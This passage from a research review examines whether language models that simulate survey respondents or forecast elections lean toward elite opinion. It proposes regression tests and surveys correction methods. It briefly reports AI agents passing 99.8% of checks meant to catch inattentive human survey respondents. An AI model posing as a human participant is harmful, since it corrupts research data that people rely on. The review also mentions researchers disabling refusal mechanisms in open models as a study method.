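The twins in Peng and colleagues' study overstated people's willingness to pay taxes for everyone's healthcare. This overstates support for the elite position only if the elite in question favours such taxes, as many academics do but many business owners do not. Lee and colleagues found that models were also more inclined to expect the results advocates hoped for from health interventions than from trade policies, but those predictions were about whether the policies would work, not whether people would like them.

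Researchers have shown that models can predict many effects and, separately, that some simulations lean toward inclusive or generous answers. But the evidence is thinnest for new, divisive policies, where an elite skew would matter most. Few studies have tested models on these policies and recorded the direction of each error along with what elites and the public actually thought.

### Preparing for a hurricane

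In an emergency, officials need to know what people will do before there is time to survey them. *Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?* (Wang, Guo and McCarty, 2026) used a survey of 946 Florida residents about Hurricane Milton, which struck in October 2024. The survey covered when people began to prepare, how long it took them, and how much stress and disruption they experienced.

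Wang and colleagues gave models the survey answers of 757 people and tested how well they could fill in missing answers for the other 189. The survey had already taken place, so this was not a forecast made before the storm. Their best version organised the information around a psychological theory in which people protect themselves according to how serious a threat seems and how well they think they can cope. Its RMSE was 1.439, slightly better than the 1.496 of the best conventional method. Its average signed error was −0.121, compared with −0.631 for one conventional method.

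That small average concealed larger errors in opposite directions. Wang and colleagues counted people as especially vulnerable if at least two of four descriptions applied to them: having a low income, belonging to a racial minority, renting their home and having a health problem. Such people made up 72 of the 189, or 38%, and every type of model tended to predict answers that were too low for them. To see how the errors can cancel, suppose the average error was −0.8 for the vulnerable and +0.3 for everyone else:

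0.38 × (−0.8) + 0.62 × 0.3 ≈ −0.12

An official who looked only at the total would think the predictions were nearly unbiased. On a question where higher numbers mean more disruption, the same predictions would make the worst-affected households look better off than they were.

This resembles a blind spot of well-off people, who may not realise how long it takes to prepare for a storm without a car or a day off. But Wang and colleagues didn't compare the errors with what elites believed, so the errors can't be counted as support for an elite position. The models may simply have predicted that unusual households would behave more like average ones.

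Online surveys can make a simulation look more accurate than it is, because some of the "human" answers it is compared with may come from language models. Wang and colleagues cite Westwood (2025), in which AI agents passed 99.8% of the checks meant to catch inattentive respondents. More than a third of the people on Prolific, a site where researchers recruit participants, admitted using language models to answer open-ended questions.

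### When a party can use simulated focus groups

Political parties also run focus groups to hear people discuss a proposal. "Fake Plastic Voters", a paper by Claudio Novelli, a researcher at Yale's Digital Ethics Lab, and his colleagues, sets out when a simulated group might be used instead. Novelli explained their rules to Karpas (2026) in *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*.

Under these rules, a party should not use simulated voters to understand how people feel about a subject or to make sense of politics. Much of what a party learns from a real focus group comes from body language, silence and embarrassment, which a simulation leaves out. If the party is deciding what to do, such as which message to try, a simulation may be acceptable, depending on how much is at stake and how closely the simulated voters resemble real ones. Internal brainstorming carries little risk, but Novelli gives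 entering an alliance with another party as an example of a decision too important for simulated voters.

Novelli considers a persona invented by a chatbot the weakest option. He prefers a simulated population that statistically matches the public's characteristics without copying specific people. Digital twins resemble real individuals more closely but raise legal problems and need more computing power. They may not justify these drawbacks, since Peng and colleagues found that twins built from hundreds of a person's answers were no more accurate than those built from 14 demographic facts.

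The advice to use simulations only for early, low-risk work agrees with other research. Wang and colleagues cite a review of 285 comparisons between simulated and real people, which found models most credible in the early stages of designing a study. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* finds that simulated participants sometimes approximate real ones but are unreliable as replacements. None of this research tests Novelli's rules, and a political party could follow them and still get a misleading answer about a slogan.

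Novelli worries mainly that models using invented personas reproduce average people well and unusual people badly. In politics, unusual people can change the minds of people around them. The politicians Broockman and Skovron studied seem to have had the opposite problem of hearing too much from a vocal minority. A simulated focus group might correct for that, but it could also miss the few angry people who would start a backlash.

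Jennifer Stromer-Galley, who studies political campaigns at Syracuse University, told Karpas that she worries about what happens when elites use AI to learn what the public thinks and then repeat the answer to the public. Politicians help decide which ideas people hear about. If a simulation wrongly predicts that voters will dislike a policy and a party drops it, nobody runs the campaign that would have shown the error. Articles about the decision may then become training text for the next model.

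## How to test for an elite skew

A few errors toward elite opinion prove little, because almost any error in predicting public opinion goes either toward elite opinion or away from it. An elite skew is a pattern across many questions in which the model's prediction moves further from the public's answer toward the elites' as the two groups disagree more. A test therefore needs three percentages for each question: the public's support for a policy (p), elites' support (q) and the model's prediction of public support (m). Nobody appears to have published a test with all three, so the regression below is a proposal, although researchers have already tried several of the designs that would support it.

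### Comparing errors with the elite-public gap

One can think of the model's prediction as a mixture of the two real answers:

m = a + (1 − b)p + bq

The constant a covers any tendency to overestimate or underestimate support for all policies equally, and b measures the skew. If b = 0, elite opinion makes no difference to the prediction. If b = 1, the model's prediction of public opinion matches elite opinion, apart from the constant.

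Suppose 40% of the public and 60% of elites support a policy, and the model predicts 50%. With a = 0,

50 = (1 − b) × 40 + b × 60

so b = 0.5, and the prediction lies halfway between the public and elites. A single question can't determine both a and b, so a researcher would fit the equation to many questions at once. Subtracting p from both sides gives an equivalent form that is easier to interpret:

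m − p = a + b(q − p)

The left side is the model's signed error, and the bracket on the right is the elite-public gap. A negative b would mean the model leans away from elites. Degree holders, politicians and experts often disagree with one another, so each group needs its own test.

This equation tests for the preference form of elite skew. To test for the expectation form, the researcher would replace q with elites' average estimate of public support. Broockman and Skovron's politicians put support for background checks on gun sales at 48.5%, when it was actually 84.3%. A model that predicted about 66% would be halfway between the true figure and the politicians' estimate.

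The test needs many questions if models also make large random errors on individual topics. The standard error of b is roughly the standard deviation of those errors, divided by the standard deviation of the elite-public gap and by the square root of the number of questions. If the errors have a standard deviation of 15 points and the gaps have one of 10 points, nine questions give a standard error of 0.5, which is too large to be useful. A hundred questions reduce it to 0.15.

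The closest thing to a precedent is Powdthavee and Geiger (2026), *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action*. They asked four models what people in 125 countries believe about their compatriots' willingness to give money to fight climate change. They ran the same regression on the models' predictions and on real survey answers, to see whether each country characteristic had the same influence on both. A country's average education was not significantly related to the real answers (a standardised coefficient of 0.065), but it was significantly related to the predictions of GPT-4o mini (0.154) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.100). The estimates are too imprecise to show that the models gave education too much weight, and a country's education level doesn't measure the opinions of its elites. But adding a measure of elite opinion to such a regression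 would not be difficult.

### Separating an elite skew from other errors

A positive b can have causes other than an elite skew. The table shows the errors, in points, that four tendencies would produce on invented policies. The tendencies are an elite skew of b = 0.5, a liberal lean and a preference for the status quo worth ten points each, and caution that moves every estimate halfway to 50%.

| Policy | Public support | Elite support | Elite skew | Liberal lean | Status quo preference | Caution |
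|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal change that elites favour | 40% | 60% | +10 | +10 | −10 | +5 |
| Conservative change that elites favour | 40% | 60% | +10 | −10 | −10 | +5 |
| Liberal change that elites oppose | 60% | 40% | −10 | +10 | −10 | −5 |
| Existing liberal law that elites favour | 60% | 80% | +10 | +10 | +10 | −5 |

A study that used only liberal changes favoured by elites couldn't distinguish an elite skew from a liberal lean, however many questions it asked. To separate the two, a study needs policies where elites are to the right of the public, or where expert opinion doesn't follow party lines, as with genetically modified food. It also needs some policies that a majority of the public supports and elites support more strongly, because caution would lower a model's forecast of support for these, while an elite skew would raise it.

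Even a varied set of questions isn't enough without further terms in the equation. A forecaster who answered 50% to all four questions in the table would get b = 0.33 without knowing anything about elites. A fuller version is

m − p = a + b(q − p) + cL + dS + h(50 − p) + k(p₀ − p) + random error

L is +1 if "yes" is the liberal answer and −1 if "yes" is the conservative one. S is +1 if "yes" keeps the existing law and −1 if it changes the law. The h term measures caution. In the k term, p₀ is public support in the last good poll before the model's training text ended, so k measures how much the model relies on stale information. If the public has moved away from elites since then, a model that repeats the old figure will appear to have an elite skew unless the equation includes this term.

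Barmettler has done part of this separation by comparing how often models rejected progressive and conservative proposals. Grok and Mistral each rejected both kinds at similar rates (78% and 88% for Mistral, a difference that could easily be due to chance). But these were the models' own votes, and nobody has yet split their forecasts the same way.

### A false positive from sampling error

The regression could show an elite skew where none exists, because the same survey estimate of public opinion appears on both sides of the equation. Suppose half of the public and half of elites support a policy, and the model correctly predicts 50%. By chance, the survey finds only 45% support among the public. The model then seems five points too high, and elites seem five points more supportive than the public. The model's apparent error matches the apparent gap between elites and the public, although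 neither is real.

For a model that is always right, and an elite figure without sampling error, the expected result is

apparent b = variance of the sampling error / (variance of the true gap + variance of the sampling error)

A survey of 400 people has a sampling error of about 2.5 points. If the true gaps between elites and the public have a standard deviation of five points, a perfect model would have b = 6.25 / (25 + 6.25) = 0.2. With 100 people per question, b would be 0.5. Giving p and q separate coefficients doesn't solve the problem, because noise in p shrinks p's coefficient and shifts some of the weight to q whenever p and q are correlated.

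One remedy is to divide the survey's respondents at random into halves A and B. The researcher measures the model's error against half A and the elite-public gap against half B. An unlucky half A then no longer distorts the gap, and the false positive disappears. However, noise in half B now makes a real skew look smaller. With 400 people split in two, a true b of 0.5 would come out at about 0.33. Dividing one covariance by another corrects this as well:

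b = cov(q − p_B, m − p_A) / cov(q − p_B, q − p_A)

Covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. Statisticians call this split-sample estimate an instrumental-variable estimate. A small elite sample also needs to be split. Splitting is essential if the elites are simply the graduates in the same survey, because their answers are also part of the public figure. The same applies wherever p appears in the fuller equation.

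Splitting the survey sample can't remove an error that both halves share. If too few people without degrees answered the survey, both halves will be too close to elite opinion, and the regression will understate the skew. A second survey, by another organisation that finds respondents differently, would protect better against this.

### Choosing events before they happen

Events need a slightly different equation, because an election is won or lost and has no true percentage to compare with a forecast probability. Before the event, the researcher would record the probability given by elites (e), by the public (c) and by the model (m). Afterwards, the outcome (y) is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The test is then

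m − y = a + b(e − c)

A good forecaster's errors should not be predictable from information available at the time, so b should be about zero. A positive b means the model overestimated the probability of events that elites thought more likely than the public did.

The researcher has to choose the events before knowing how they turned out. Suppose elites and a forecaster both give an 80% chance to each of 100 events, and 80 of them happen. The forecaster is perfectly calibrated, but someone who studies only the 20 events that didn't happen will find that the forecaster was 80 points too high on every one, just as the elites were. People remember Brexit because elites got it wrong, which makes it a good illustration of elite error but a poor test for an elite skew.

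Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, showed how badly such selection can mislead. They simulated 10,000 outcomes and compared an ideal forecaster, who knew everything that was predictable, with an "extremist" who added 2.5 to each ideal forecast. The ideal forecaster's average squared error was 0.67 and the extremist's was 6.96. On the highest 5% of outcomes alone, the figures were 2.12 and 1.61, so the extremist appeared better.

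The remedy is to group cases by what forecasters predicted. Tichy (2023), in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, explains this with supermarket sales. No forecast can be below zero, so any sensible forecast for an item that sold nothing will turn out too high. But it is fair to take all the items that were forecast to sell ten and check whether they sold ten on average. Likewise, a researcher can choose elections in which elites were confident and the public was not, since both facts are known beforehand. Barmettler avoided selecting by outcome differently, by including every Swiss national vote over five years except two with an unsuitable format.

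### Many races, few independent cases

A national election with hundreds of races provides fewer independent tests than it has races, because a swing toward one party affects most races and pollsters tend to have trouble reaching the same kinds of people everywhere. *Efficient scenario analysis in real-time Bayesian election forecasting* (2025) notes that averaging polls often can't remove this kind of polling error, and that polls alone don't reveal how large it is in the current election.

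Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024), in *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, give a formula for the uncertainty in a forecaster's measured accuracy after T elections with N races each:

variance = σ²(1 − ρ) / (N × T) + σ²ρ / T

σ² is the variance for a single race, and ρ is the correlation between success in one race and success in another in the same election. More races shrink only the first part. For a single election, the formula implies that N races are worth N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ] independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, the 14 races in Verasight's Senate test would be worth fewer than two, and even a thousand races would be worth only two.

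Grimmer and colleagues calculate that a forecaster who picks the right president 75% of the time would need 24 elections, or 96 years, to have a 95% chance of a better record than someone tossing a coin. Measuring errors in vote share is quicker because it uses more information than counting winners. But if the error that all races share has a standard deviation of four points across elections, estimating the average lean with a standard error of about one point would still take 16 elections, far more than a single country holds in a few years.

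A test would therefore use referendums and elections in several countries. Before each vote, researchers would survey elites and the public about what they want and what they expect, and save the model's forecast. The analysis would treat each voting day, not each race, as one case. Switzerland would be a good place to start because it holds frequent referendums, with both close and lopsided results. In the 48 that Barmettler used, the winning side's share ranged from 50.4% to 84.1%. But Swiss voters often decide several proposals on the same day, so those 48 referendums come from only about 20 voting days. Votes in different countries aren't completely independent either, since a worldwide rise in prices can hurt many governments in the same year.

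Nobody seems to have used this design on language models. Forecasting contests already save predictions before the outcome is known, but they lack a matching record of what elites and the public expected.

### Telling a model to forget

Waiting for new elections is slow, so researchers would like to test models on old ones. Contamination makes this difficult, as with the simulated elections of 2020 and earlier. Telling the model to ignore everything it learned after a certain date seems like an easy solution.

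Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tested whether models can ignore what they know when told to. They gave nine models 477 forecasting questions, of which 201 had closed before any model's training cutoff and 276 after every model's. The models did much better on the older questions, whose answers they had probably read. Telling them to use only knowledge from before 2023 removed only 48% of that advantage. It removed 91% on business questions but only 33% on politics and geopolitics, perhaps because elections receive so much coverage.

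The models' Brier scores were 0.11 on the older questions and 0.24 on the newer ones, but not simply because the older questions were easier. Human forecasters did about equally well on both sets, scoring 0.232 and 0.243. In another check, Li and colleagues used questions from the last quarter of 2024, a period that DeepSeek-V3.2's training text covered and GPT-5.1's did not. DeepSeek scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204, although GPT-5.1 did slightly better on questions that neither model's training text covered.

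Reading a model's reasoning doesn't reliably reveal the problem. Models built for long reasoning had a larger remaining advantage than the others (0.097 against 0.067), although 98.8% of their written reasoning contained no obvious reference to later events. In one of the obvious cases, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a 100% chance that a new country would join NATO in 2023 and mentioned that the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments had ratified the application.

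Contamination can hide the errors that a test for elite skew is meant to find. A model whose training data includes the Brexit result may give Leave a better chance than it would have if the data had ended in early 2016, even when told to ignore the result. The test would then understate how closely the model's errors match the experts'.

Other safeguards have their own weaknesses:

- Researchers can hide names and dates. But *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) describes work by Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu in which models still recalled past economic figures after such masking.
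- They can ask the model to recall the result and proceed if it fails. *Evaluating LIM Trading Agents* (2026) points out that a failed attempt doesn't prove that the information is absent.
- They can compare accuracy before and after the training text ends. But the questions may differ in difficulty. In the Polymarket test by Li, Li and Cong, Claude Opus 4.1 did worse on the older questions (0.211) than on the newer ones (0.183), the opposite of what memory alone would produce.
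- They can train a model only on text from before a chosen date. *Fake Date Tests* (2026) notes that such models are several orders of magnitude smaller than modern ones, so their skew may be different too.

The safest approach is to use events that take place after the model's release. *Fake Date Tests* prefers the release date to the developer's stated training cutoff, which is often vague. Li, Li and Cong's list illustrates the problem by giving Claude Sonnet 4.6 a release date of December 2025 and a training cutoff of January 2026, which can't both be right. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) takes the stricter approach of collecting models' predictions of economic statistics before the official figures come out.

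### Finding the cause

If the regression does find a skew, the next step is to change one thing at a time and see whether b changes.

| Comparison | What a smaller b in the second version would suggest |
|---|---|
| Post-trained model, then its base model | Post-training adds to the skew |
| With search, then without | The skew comes partly from articles the model finds |
| With personas, then a direct question | The skew comes partly from how the model plays people |
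| English, then another language | The skew comes partly from English-language sources |

Researchers have made all four comparisons to measure accuracy or general political lean, but not b. Their results show where measuring b this way could go wrong.

Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, compared three base models with their post-trained versions on 59 questions about the economy from a Pew survey. In one task, the models answered as individual people. In the other, they estimated what percentage of people would choose each option. For the largest pair, both versions of OLMo, the error is the average percentage of answers that would have to change to match the real ones:

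| Task | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Answering as individuals | 27% | 43% |
| Estimating percentages | 22% | 19% |

The base model was better at simulating respondents, while the post-trained model was better at estimating directly. A comparison of a base model's simulated respondents with an assistant's direct estimates would therefore vary both the model and the method. Post-trained models also exaggerated the differences between groups to about twice their real size, while base models shrank them to about 70% of it.

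Developers rarely release the base versions of their best models, but with open models, researchers can disable the internal mechanism behind refusals, which removes one effect of post-training. Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, did this to three models predicting Taiwanese voters' answers. Accuracy fell by 6.1 points for gpt-oss and 2.3 for Gemma 3, and hardly changed for Qwen 3.5. If post-training affects the elite skew this unevenly, a result for one company's model won't apply to another's.

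*Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* found no consistent benefit from search. A more informative experiment would give the model only polls, then only commentary, and then both. If b rose when the model read commentary, that would be direct evidence that it picks up elite views from the articles it finds.

For personas, the researcher can ask for the whole public's opinion directly and compare the answer with the weighted total from simulated people.

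Changing the language is the hardest comparison to interpret. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) had four models predict how people in 16 societies would judge everyday behaviour, in English and in the local languages. The models predicted larger differences between societies in the local languages, but those differences were more accurate for only two of the models. In *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026), models given translated questions about countries' political history often still reasoned in English. An unchanged b in another language would therefore not rule out English-language sources as the cause.

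### Baselines and early checks

Running the same regression on forecasts from a simple statistical method provides a baseline. If a method that uses no elite commentary gets the same b as the language model, the survey or the choice of questions probably produced the result. The crudest such baseline is a forecast of 50% on every question.

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, used a better baseline, a table of the most common real answer among people with the same characteristics. On American social attitudes, the table predicted 58.9% of individual answers correctly, and none of the four language models tested did better. On values in 63 countries, the table predicted 38.8% correctly and the models between 17% and 28%. Using a larger model didn't solve the problem. However, when asked for probabilities, the models reproduced the overall spread of answers fairly well.

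Ku and colleagues' cross-survey transfer test makes it harder for a model to succeed by remembering published results. They gave each model a Taiwanese voter's answers to 28 questions and had it predict the same person's answers to 14 others. The best model got 52.1% right, compared with 46.6% for always choosing the most common answer and 58.3% for a statistical method trained on about 960 other respondents. The prompts also included the overall distribution of answers to each question, so the test doesn't show whether the models knew what the Taiwanese public thought. A test for elite skew, which nobody has reported running, would leave out those distributions and check whether a model's wrong predictions for people without degrees tend to match graduates' answers.

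Some checks need no survey at all. Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2025), in *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?*, proposed three for use before anyone pays for human data, and tried them on ratings of how harmful various claims were:

- The model's answer for an average person should lie between its answers for the groups that make up the population. On four divisive topics, Mistral's "average" ratings never fitted between its ratings for men and for women.
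- Answers should stay fairly stable when the developer makes a minor update. GPT-3.5's did not, even for harmless claims such as "A circle is round."
- Differences between groups should appear where people familiar with the subject expect them. GPT-4 rated claims about abortion almost identically for men and women.

None of the models passed every check. The first check could become a quick test for elite skew if it used education instead of gender. Suppose 40% of adults have degrees, and a model estimates that 60% of graduates and 50% of everyone else support a policy. Its estimate for the whole public should be 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 50 = 54%. An estimate of 58% would in effect count graduates as 80% of adults. This version is also a proposal, and a model could pass it while being wrong about both groups.

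## How to correct the skew

A forecaster who finds or suspects a skew can change the prompt, look inside the model, train it further or adjust its answers afterwards. The cheapest remedies need no new human data. The most dependable one needs a random sample of the public, which is the expense people hope to avoid by simulating a survey. Researchers have tested whether these remedies reduce error in general, but not whether they reduce elite skew in particular.

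### Changing the prompt

Rewording a question is an easy correction to try. Chapala and colleagues tested four changes on their ten ANES questions. One put the question in neutral, third-person language, and another reversed its meaning. The other two told the model either to reason analytically or to be sincere. These instructions gave no systematic benefit, and reversing the questions gave mixed results. The neutral, third-person wording brought the simulated answers closer to the survey for two of the three models, but third-person phrasing alone did so more reliably. In a survey of three Western countries outside the United States, rewording helped on only some questions.

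The personas did not include education or income, so these tests can't show whether rewording makes a simulated person without a degree sound less like a graduate.

Another free change is to ask one question at a time. In *Beyond the Mean*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) simulated a South Korean survey from May 2020 in which 1,466 people rated 36 claims about COVID-19, half of them false, on a scale from 1 (not accurate at all) to 4 (very accurate).

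| Source of ratings | False claims | True claims | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 2.04 | 3.13 | 1.09 |
| Model, all claims in one prompt | 1.77 | 3.45 | 1.68 |
| Model, one claim per prompt | 2.01 | 2.98 | 0.97 |
| Model, one claim per prompt, with five real people's answers as examples | 2.02 | 3.13 | 1.11 |

The simulated public was much too good at telling true claims from false ones when all the claims were in one prompt. A health ministry that relied on it would have underestimated how many people believed the rumours. Asking about one claim at a time removed most of this excess knowledge, and adding five people's answers made both averages almost exactly match the real public's.

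It is hard to know in advance which prompt will work. Choi and colleagues cite research by Cummins in which 252 reasonable ways of setting up a simulation produced very different conclusions. A researcher who tries many prompts and keeps the one that best matches the last survey may only have found a prompt whose errors happen to cancel out on that survey.

### Asking for the whole distribution

A model that gives one answer at a time can represent a minority only by sometimes giving the minority's answer, which post-trained models seldom do. The alternative is to ask the model, in a single question, what percentage of the group would choose each answer. In *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025), a model asked how much a group trusts vaccines might reply that 70% trust them a lot, 20% somewhat, 5% not much and 5% not at all. The researchers asked three times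 and averaged the replies. They also tried collecting five separate answers, but each of those counts for 20%, so they can't accurately represent a 5% minority.

According to *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025), Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto found that the percentages a model states outperformed both the probabilities it assigns to each answer and a series of single answers. Stated percentages also did better in *Speak vs. Know* and in the test of GPT-4o-mini on 84 policy questions.

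Collecting more single answers from the model does not correct the skew, because the margin of error shrinks around the model's figure, not the public's. *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (2025) illustrates this with a yes-or-no question. The estimated range was too wide to be useful with six or fewer simulated answers, and so narrow with 18 or more that it missed the true figure. A company that reports a one-point margin of error from 10,000 simulated interviews is making the same mistake.

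Asking a model for percentages mainly corrects its estimate of how much opinion varies. If the model has learned from commentators that 60% of the public supports a policy when only 45% does, its answer may still be 60%.

### Reading the model's internal states

A model may also hold useful information that never reaches its answer. Hübner (2026), writing for the University of Bayreuth, gives the example of a model that answers "Party X" for a person it associates just as strongly with Party Y. Ball, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Between the Tokens*, tried to recover such information with a method they call mechanistic forecasting. It requires no survey answers about voting, only the parties' published positions and the make-up of the population:

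1. They collected parties' positions from voting-advice questionnaires, such as Germany's Wahl-O-Mat, and gave them to the model.
2. For each party, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity and judges whether a statement came from that party.
3. They searched the model for components that pointed in the same direction as the probe or in the opposite one. Each component is a fixed list of numbers that the model adds to its calculation, in an amount that depends on the text. They kept those that measurably affected how likely the model was to name the party.
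4. They gave the model personas, each in ten different wordings, and recorded how strongly each persona activated each party's components.
5. They averaged these scores over the personas in each group and converted them into percentages.

For one persona and one party, the score is

score = average over components of (activation × alignment with the probe)

Ball and colleagues tested seven fairly small open models on national elections in the United States, Britain, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand. They compared the internal scores and the models' ordinary answer probabilities with large election surveys. The internal scores were often closer to the surveys, especially for age, education and employment in the United States and Britain. In most countries their advantage was larger in post-trained models than in base models, which suggests that post-training hides some of what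 a model has learned about voters. Putting the same party positions in the prompt often worked less well than using the internal scores, so the added information about parties doesn't explain the gains.

The improvement was far from universal. The internal scores captured demographic differences less well in New Zealand, and did comparatively badly on immigration attitudes in Germany and political orientation in the Netherlands. Ball and colleagues recommend the method when a model spreads its ordinary answers almost evenly across categories. But the regression behind this advice focused on cases where the internal scores had already done better, so it can't show how often following the advice would make results worse. Much of the comparison also concerned the make-up of each party's voters, such as how many were over 70, and a forecast can get that right while getting the party's total vote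 wrong.

Outsiders can't use the method on closed models such as GPT or Claude, because it requires access to their internal numbers. It would also miss a skew that affects a model's internal associations as much as its answers, which may happen if the training text misdescribes working-class voters. Allmendinger told Hübner that real surveys remain indispensable for underrepresented groups, the groups an elite skew would be most likely to misrepresent.

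### Recalibrating forecasts

Forecasts of events allow a different kind of correction, because researchers can check old forecasts against what happened. Alur and colleagues used Platt scaling, which in their version stretches every forecast away from 50% to undo a model's hedging. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, and the correction raises them to a power:

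corrected odds = (original odds)^1.73

The correction raises the odds of a forecast to the power of 1.73. A forecast of 60% has odds of 1.5, which become about 2.0, or 67%. A forecast of 85% becomes 95%, and one of 50% doesn't change. Alur and colleagues took the exponent from earlier research instead of fitting it to their own questions. On ForecastBench, the correction improved the Brier score of an average of ten forecasts from 0.1140 to 0.1076. When they estimated the correction from a different set of questions, the improvement was only a little over half as large.

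The correction makes a forecast worse if it is on the wrong side of 50%. The experts on the Brexit referendum gave Remain a 62% chance on average. The correction would have raised that to 70% and worsened their Brier score from 0.38 to 0.49.

Platt scaling in this form can't remove a skew, because it adjusts forecasts above and below 50% symmetrically. It can even enlarge the skew. If an event has a 50% chance and an elite skew raises the forecast to 55%, the correction raises it further, to 59%. A researcher could instead record every forecast as the probability of the outcome elites expected, and use past questions to estimate a constant to subtract. That would target the skew directly, but it requires a record of what elites expected on many settled questions, and the skew would have to be the same on new questions.

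### Fine-tuning on survey answers

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further, in this case on real people's survey answers. Kolluri and colleagues' models improved considerably after training on 2.9 million answers. Few pollsters have that many, so Choi and colleagues tried fine-tuning with 74 people.

The result depended on how the fine-tuned model gave its answers. When it wrote them as text, its average rating for false claims was 1.57, further from the real average of 2.04 than any of the prompted simulations. With a small added classifier that picked from the fixed list of answers, the average was 2.01. This version also best predicted which people could distinguish true claims from false ones, with a correlation of 0.37. Both versions used the same starting model and the same 74 people.

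Fine-tuning can also fail to carry over to new questions. In *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025) trained models on earlier answers from survey panels and had them predict later ones. The estimated average was 7% off for a repeated question about diet, but 63% off, about as bad as random answers, for a new question about how well Supreme Court justices keep their politics out of their decisions. A campaign that wants to know how people will react to a new proposal also has no earlier answers about it to train on.

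Training on an unrepresentative sample might make a skew worse. Holtdirk, Assenmacher and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Learning from Convenience Samples*, with the same survey of the 2017 German election that von der Heyde and colleagues had used. They trained each of several small Llama models on a single group, either students, residents of the eastern state of Thuringia or unemployed people. The models then predicted how a cross-section of all respondents had voted.

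Training on students worked surprisingly well. The two larger fine-tuned models reproduced the overall vote shares better than they had without training, and better than GPT-4o or conventional statistical methods. Models trained on Thuringians also did better than untrained ones, although Thuringia leans right. A model can learn from such samples how people's characteristics relate to their votes, instead of just learning the group's average. A student who feels attached to the Christian Democrats probably votes much like an older person who does, so the student's answers can help the model predict the older person's vote too.

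This only works if the personas include the characteristics that distinguish the sample from the public. When Holtdirk and colleagues left out party attachment, the models trained on students predicted too many left-wing votes and non-voters. A sample of graduates could introduce an elite skew in the same way if the personas omit the reasons graduates vote differently.

Models fine-tuned on the unemployed sample predicted far too many non-voters and did no better than models without fine-tuning. GPT-4o did best without any fine-tuning. Fine-tuning probably failed mainly because the sample had only 43 people. The student sample had a similar excess of non-voters, but models trained on it did not reproduce that excess when they were given party attachment.

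With a random training sample, the fine-tuned models only matched the conventional methods. Holtdirk and colleagues therefore see little reason to fine-tune when the training sample is random and the questions have fixed answers.

### Weighting by who is in the sample

Poststratification corrects a sample that contains the wrong mix of people. *Artificially Intelligent Opinion Polling* (Cerina and Duch, 2025) applied it to real people's posts on Twitter, now X, that mentioned Trump or Biden before the 2020 election. The language model, GPT-3.5, only labelled these users. It read each user's profile and up to ten of their posts, then estimated their age, sex, ethnicity, income, education, past vote and current preference.

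Cerina and Duch then used a regression to estimate the vote in each of 117,844 small population groups, and weighted the groups by their true size. Demographic weighting wasn't enough, because supporters of one party may post more than similar people who support the other. For any party,

odds in the sample = true odds × (chance that a supporter is in the sample / chance that anyone else is)

Suppose half of the public supports the Democrats, and their supporters are twice as likely as everyone else to be in the sample. The odds in the sample are two to one, which looks like 67% support. Dividing the odds by two restores the correct 50%. But working out that ratio requires already knowing how many supporters there are. Cerina and Duch took the level of support from the national averages of FiveThirtyEight, a polling website, so an error shared by most polls would carry over into their estimates.

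These are the errors in the margin between the parties across the states, in points:

| Source | Average error toward Democrats | RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| ANES interviews, unadjusted | 8 | 17 |
| ANES interviews, adjusted | 0 | 3 |
| X users, labelled by GPT-3.5 from ten posts | 5 | 6 |
| X users, labelled by GPT-3.5 from five posts | 9 | 10 |
| X users, labelled by people | 9 | 11 |
| FiveThirtyEight's forecast | 4 | 5 |

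The adjustments greatly improved the ANES estimates and made the estimates from posts on X almost as accurate as a professional forecast. Some of the lean toward Democrats remained in the X estimates. Since the adjusted ANES estimates had no such lean, the borrowed polling average is probably not the main cause. Cerina and Duch think the correction didn't fully make up for the shortage of Republicans on X.

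The labels could also be wrong. GPT-3.5 would put about 590 more users in every 1,000 in the top income bracket than human labellers would, and 183 more among graduates. Nobody knew the users' real incomes, so the humans may have been wrong too. But if a model mistakes ordinary people for rich graduates, weighting treats their opinions as those of rich graduates, which would defeat an attempt to correct for too many educated people online.

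GPT-3.5's training text also included the 2020 result. Cerina and Duch doubt that this helped much, because the model labelled each user separately. Their first live polls of the 2024 race, in *The 2024 US Presidential Election PoSSUM Poll* (Cerina and Duch, 2024), were broadly in line with other pollsters' estimates.

Weighting can't repair wrong answers within a group. If the groups have their correct weights,

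total error = sum over groups of (group's share of the public × error within the group)

Suppose 60% of the public has no degree. If 30% of these people and 60% of graduates support a policy, overall support is 42%. Now suppose a simulation gets graduates right but makes personas without degrees answer too much like graduates, with 45% in support. If half of its personas are graduates, its unweighted estimate is 52.5%. Correct weights lower this to 51%, but the remaining nine points of error come from the wrong answers of personas without degrees (0.6 × 15 = 9). Adding more of these personas would just add more wrong answers. Cerina and Duch had a better starting point because the opinions they weighted came from real people.

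### Rectification

Wrong answers within groups require a comparison with real people. Rectification starts with a small random sample of the public who answer the question. The model then answers for the same people, and for a much larger group whose background characteristics the researcher knows:

corrected estimate = model's average for the large group + (people's average − model's average) in the small sample

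Suppose the model's average for the large group is 62%. In the small sample, the model's average is 60%, but 48% of the people support the policy. The model is 12 points too high where the researcher can check it, so the corrected estimate is 62 + (48 − 60) = 50%.

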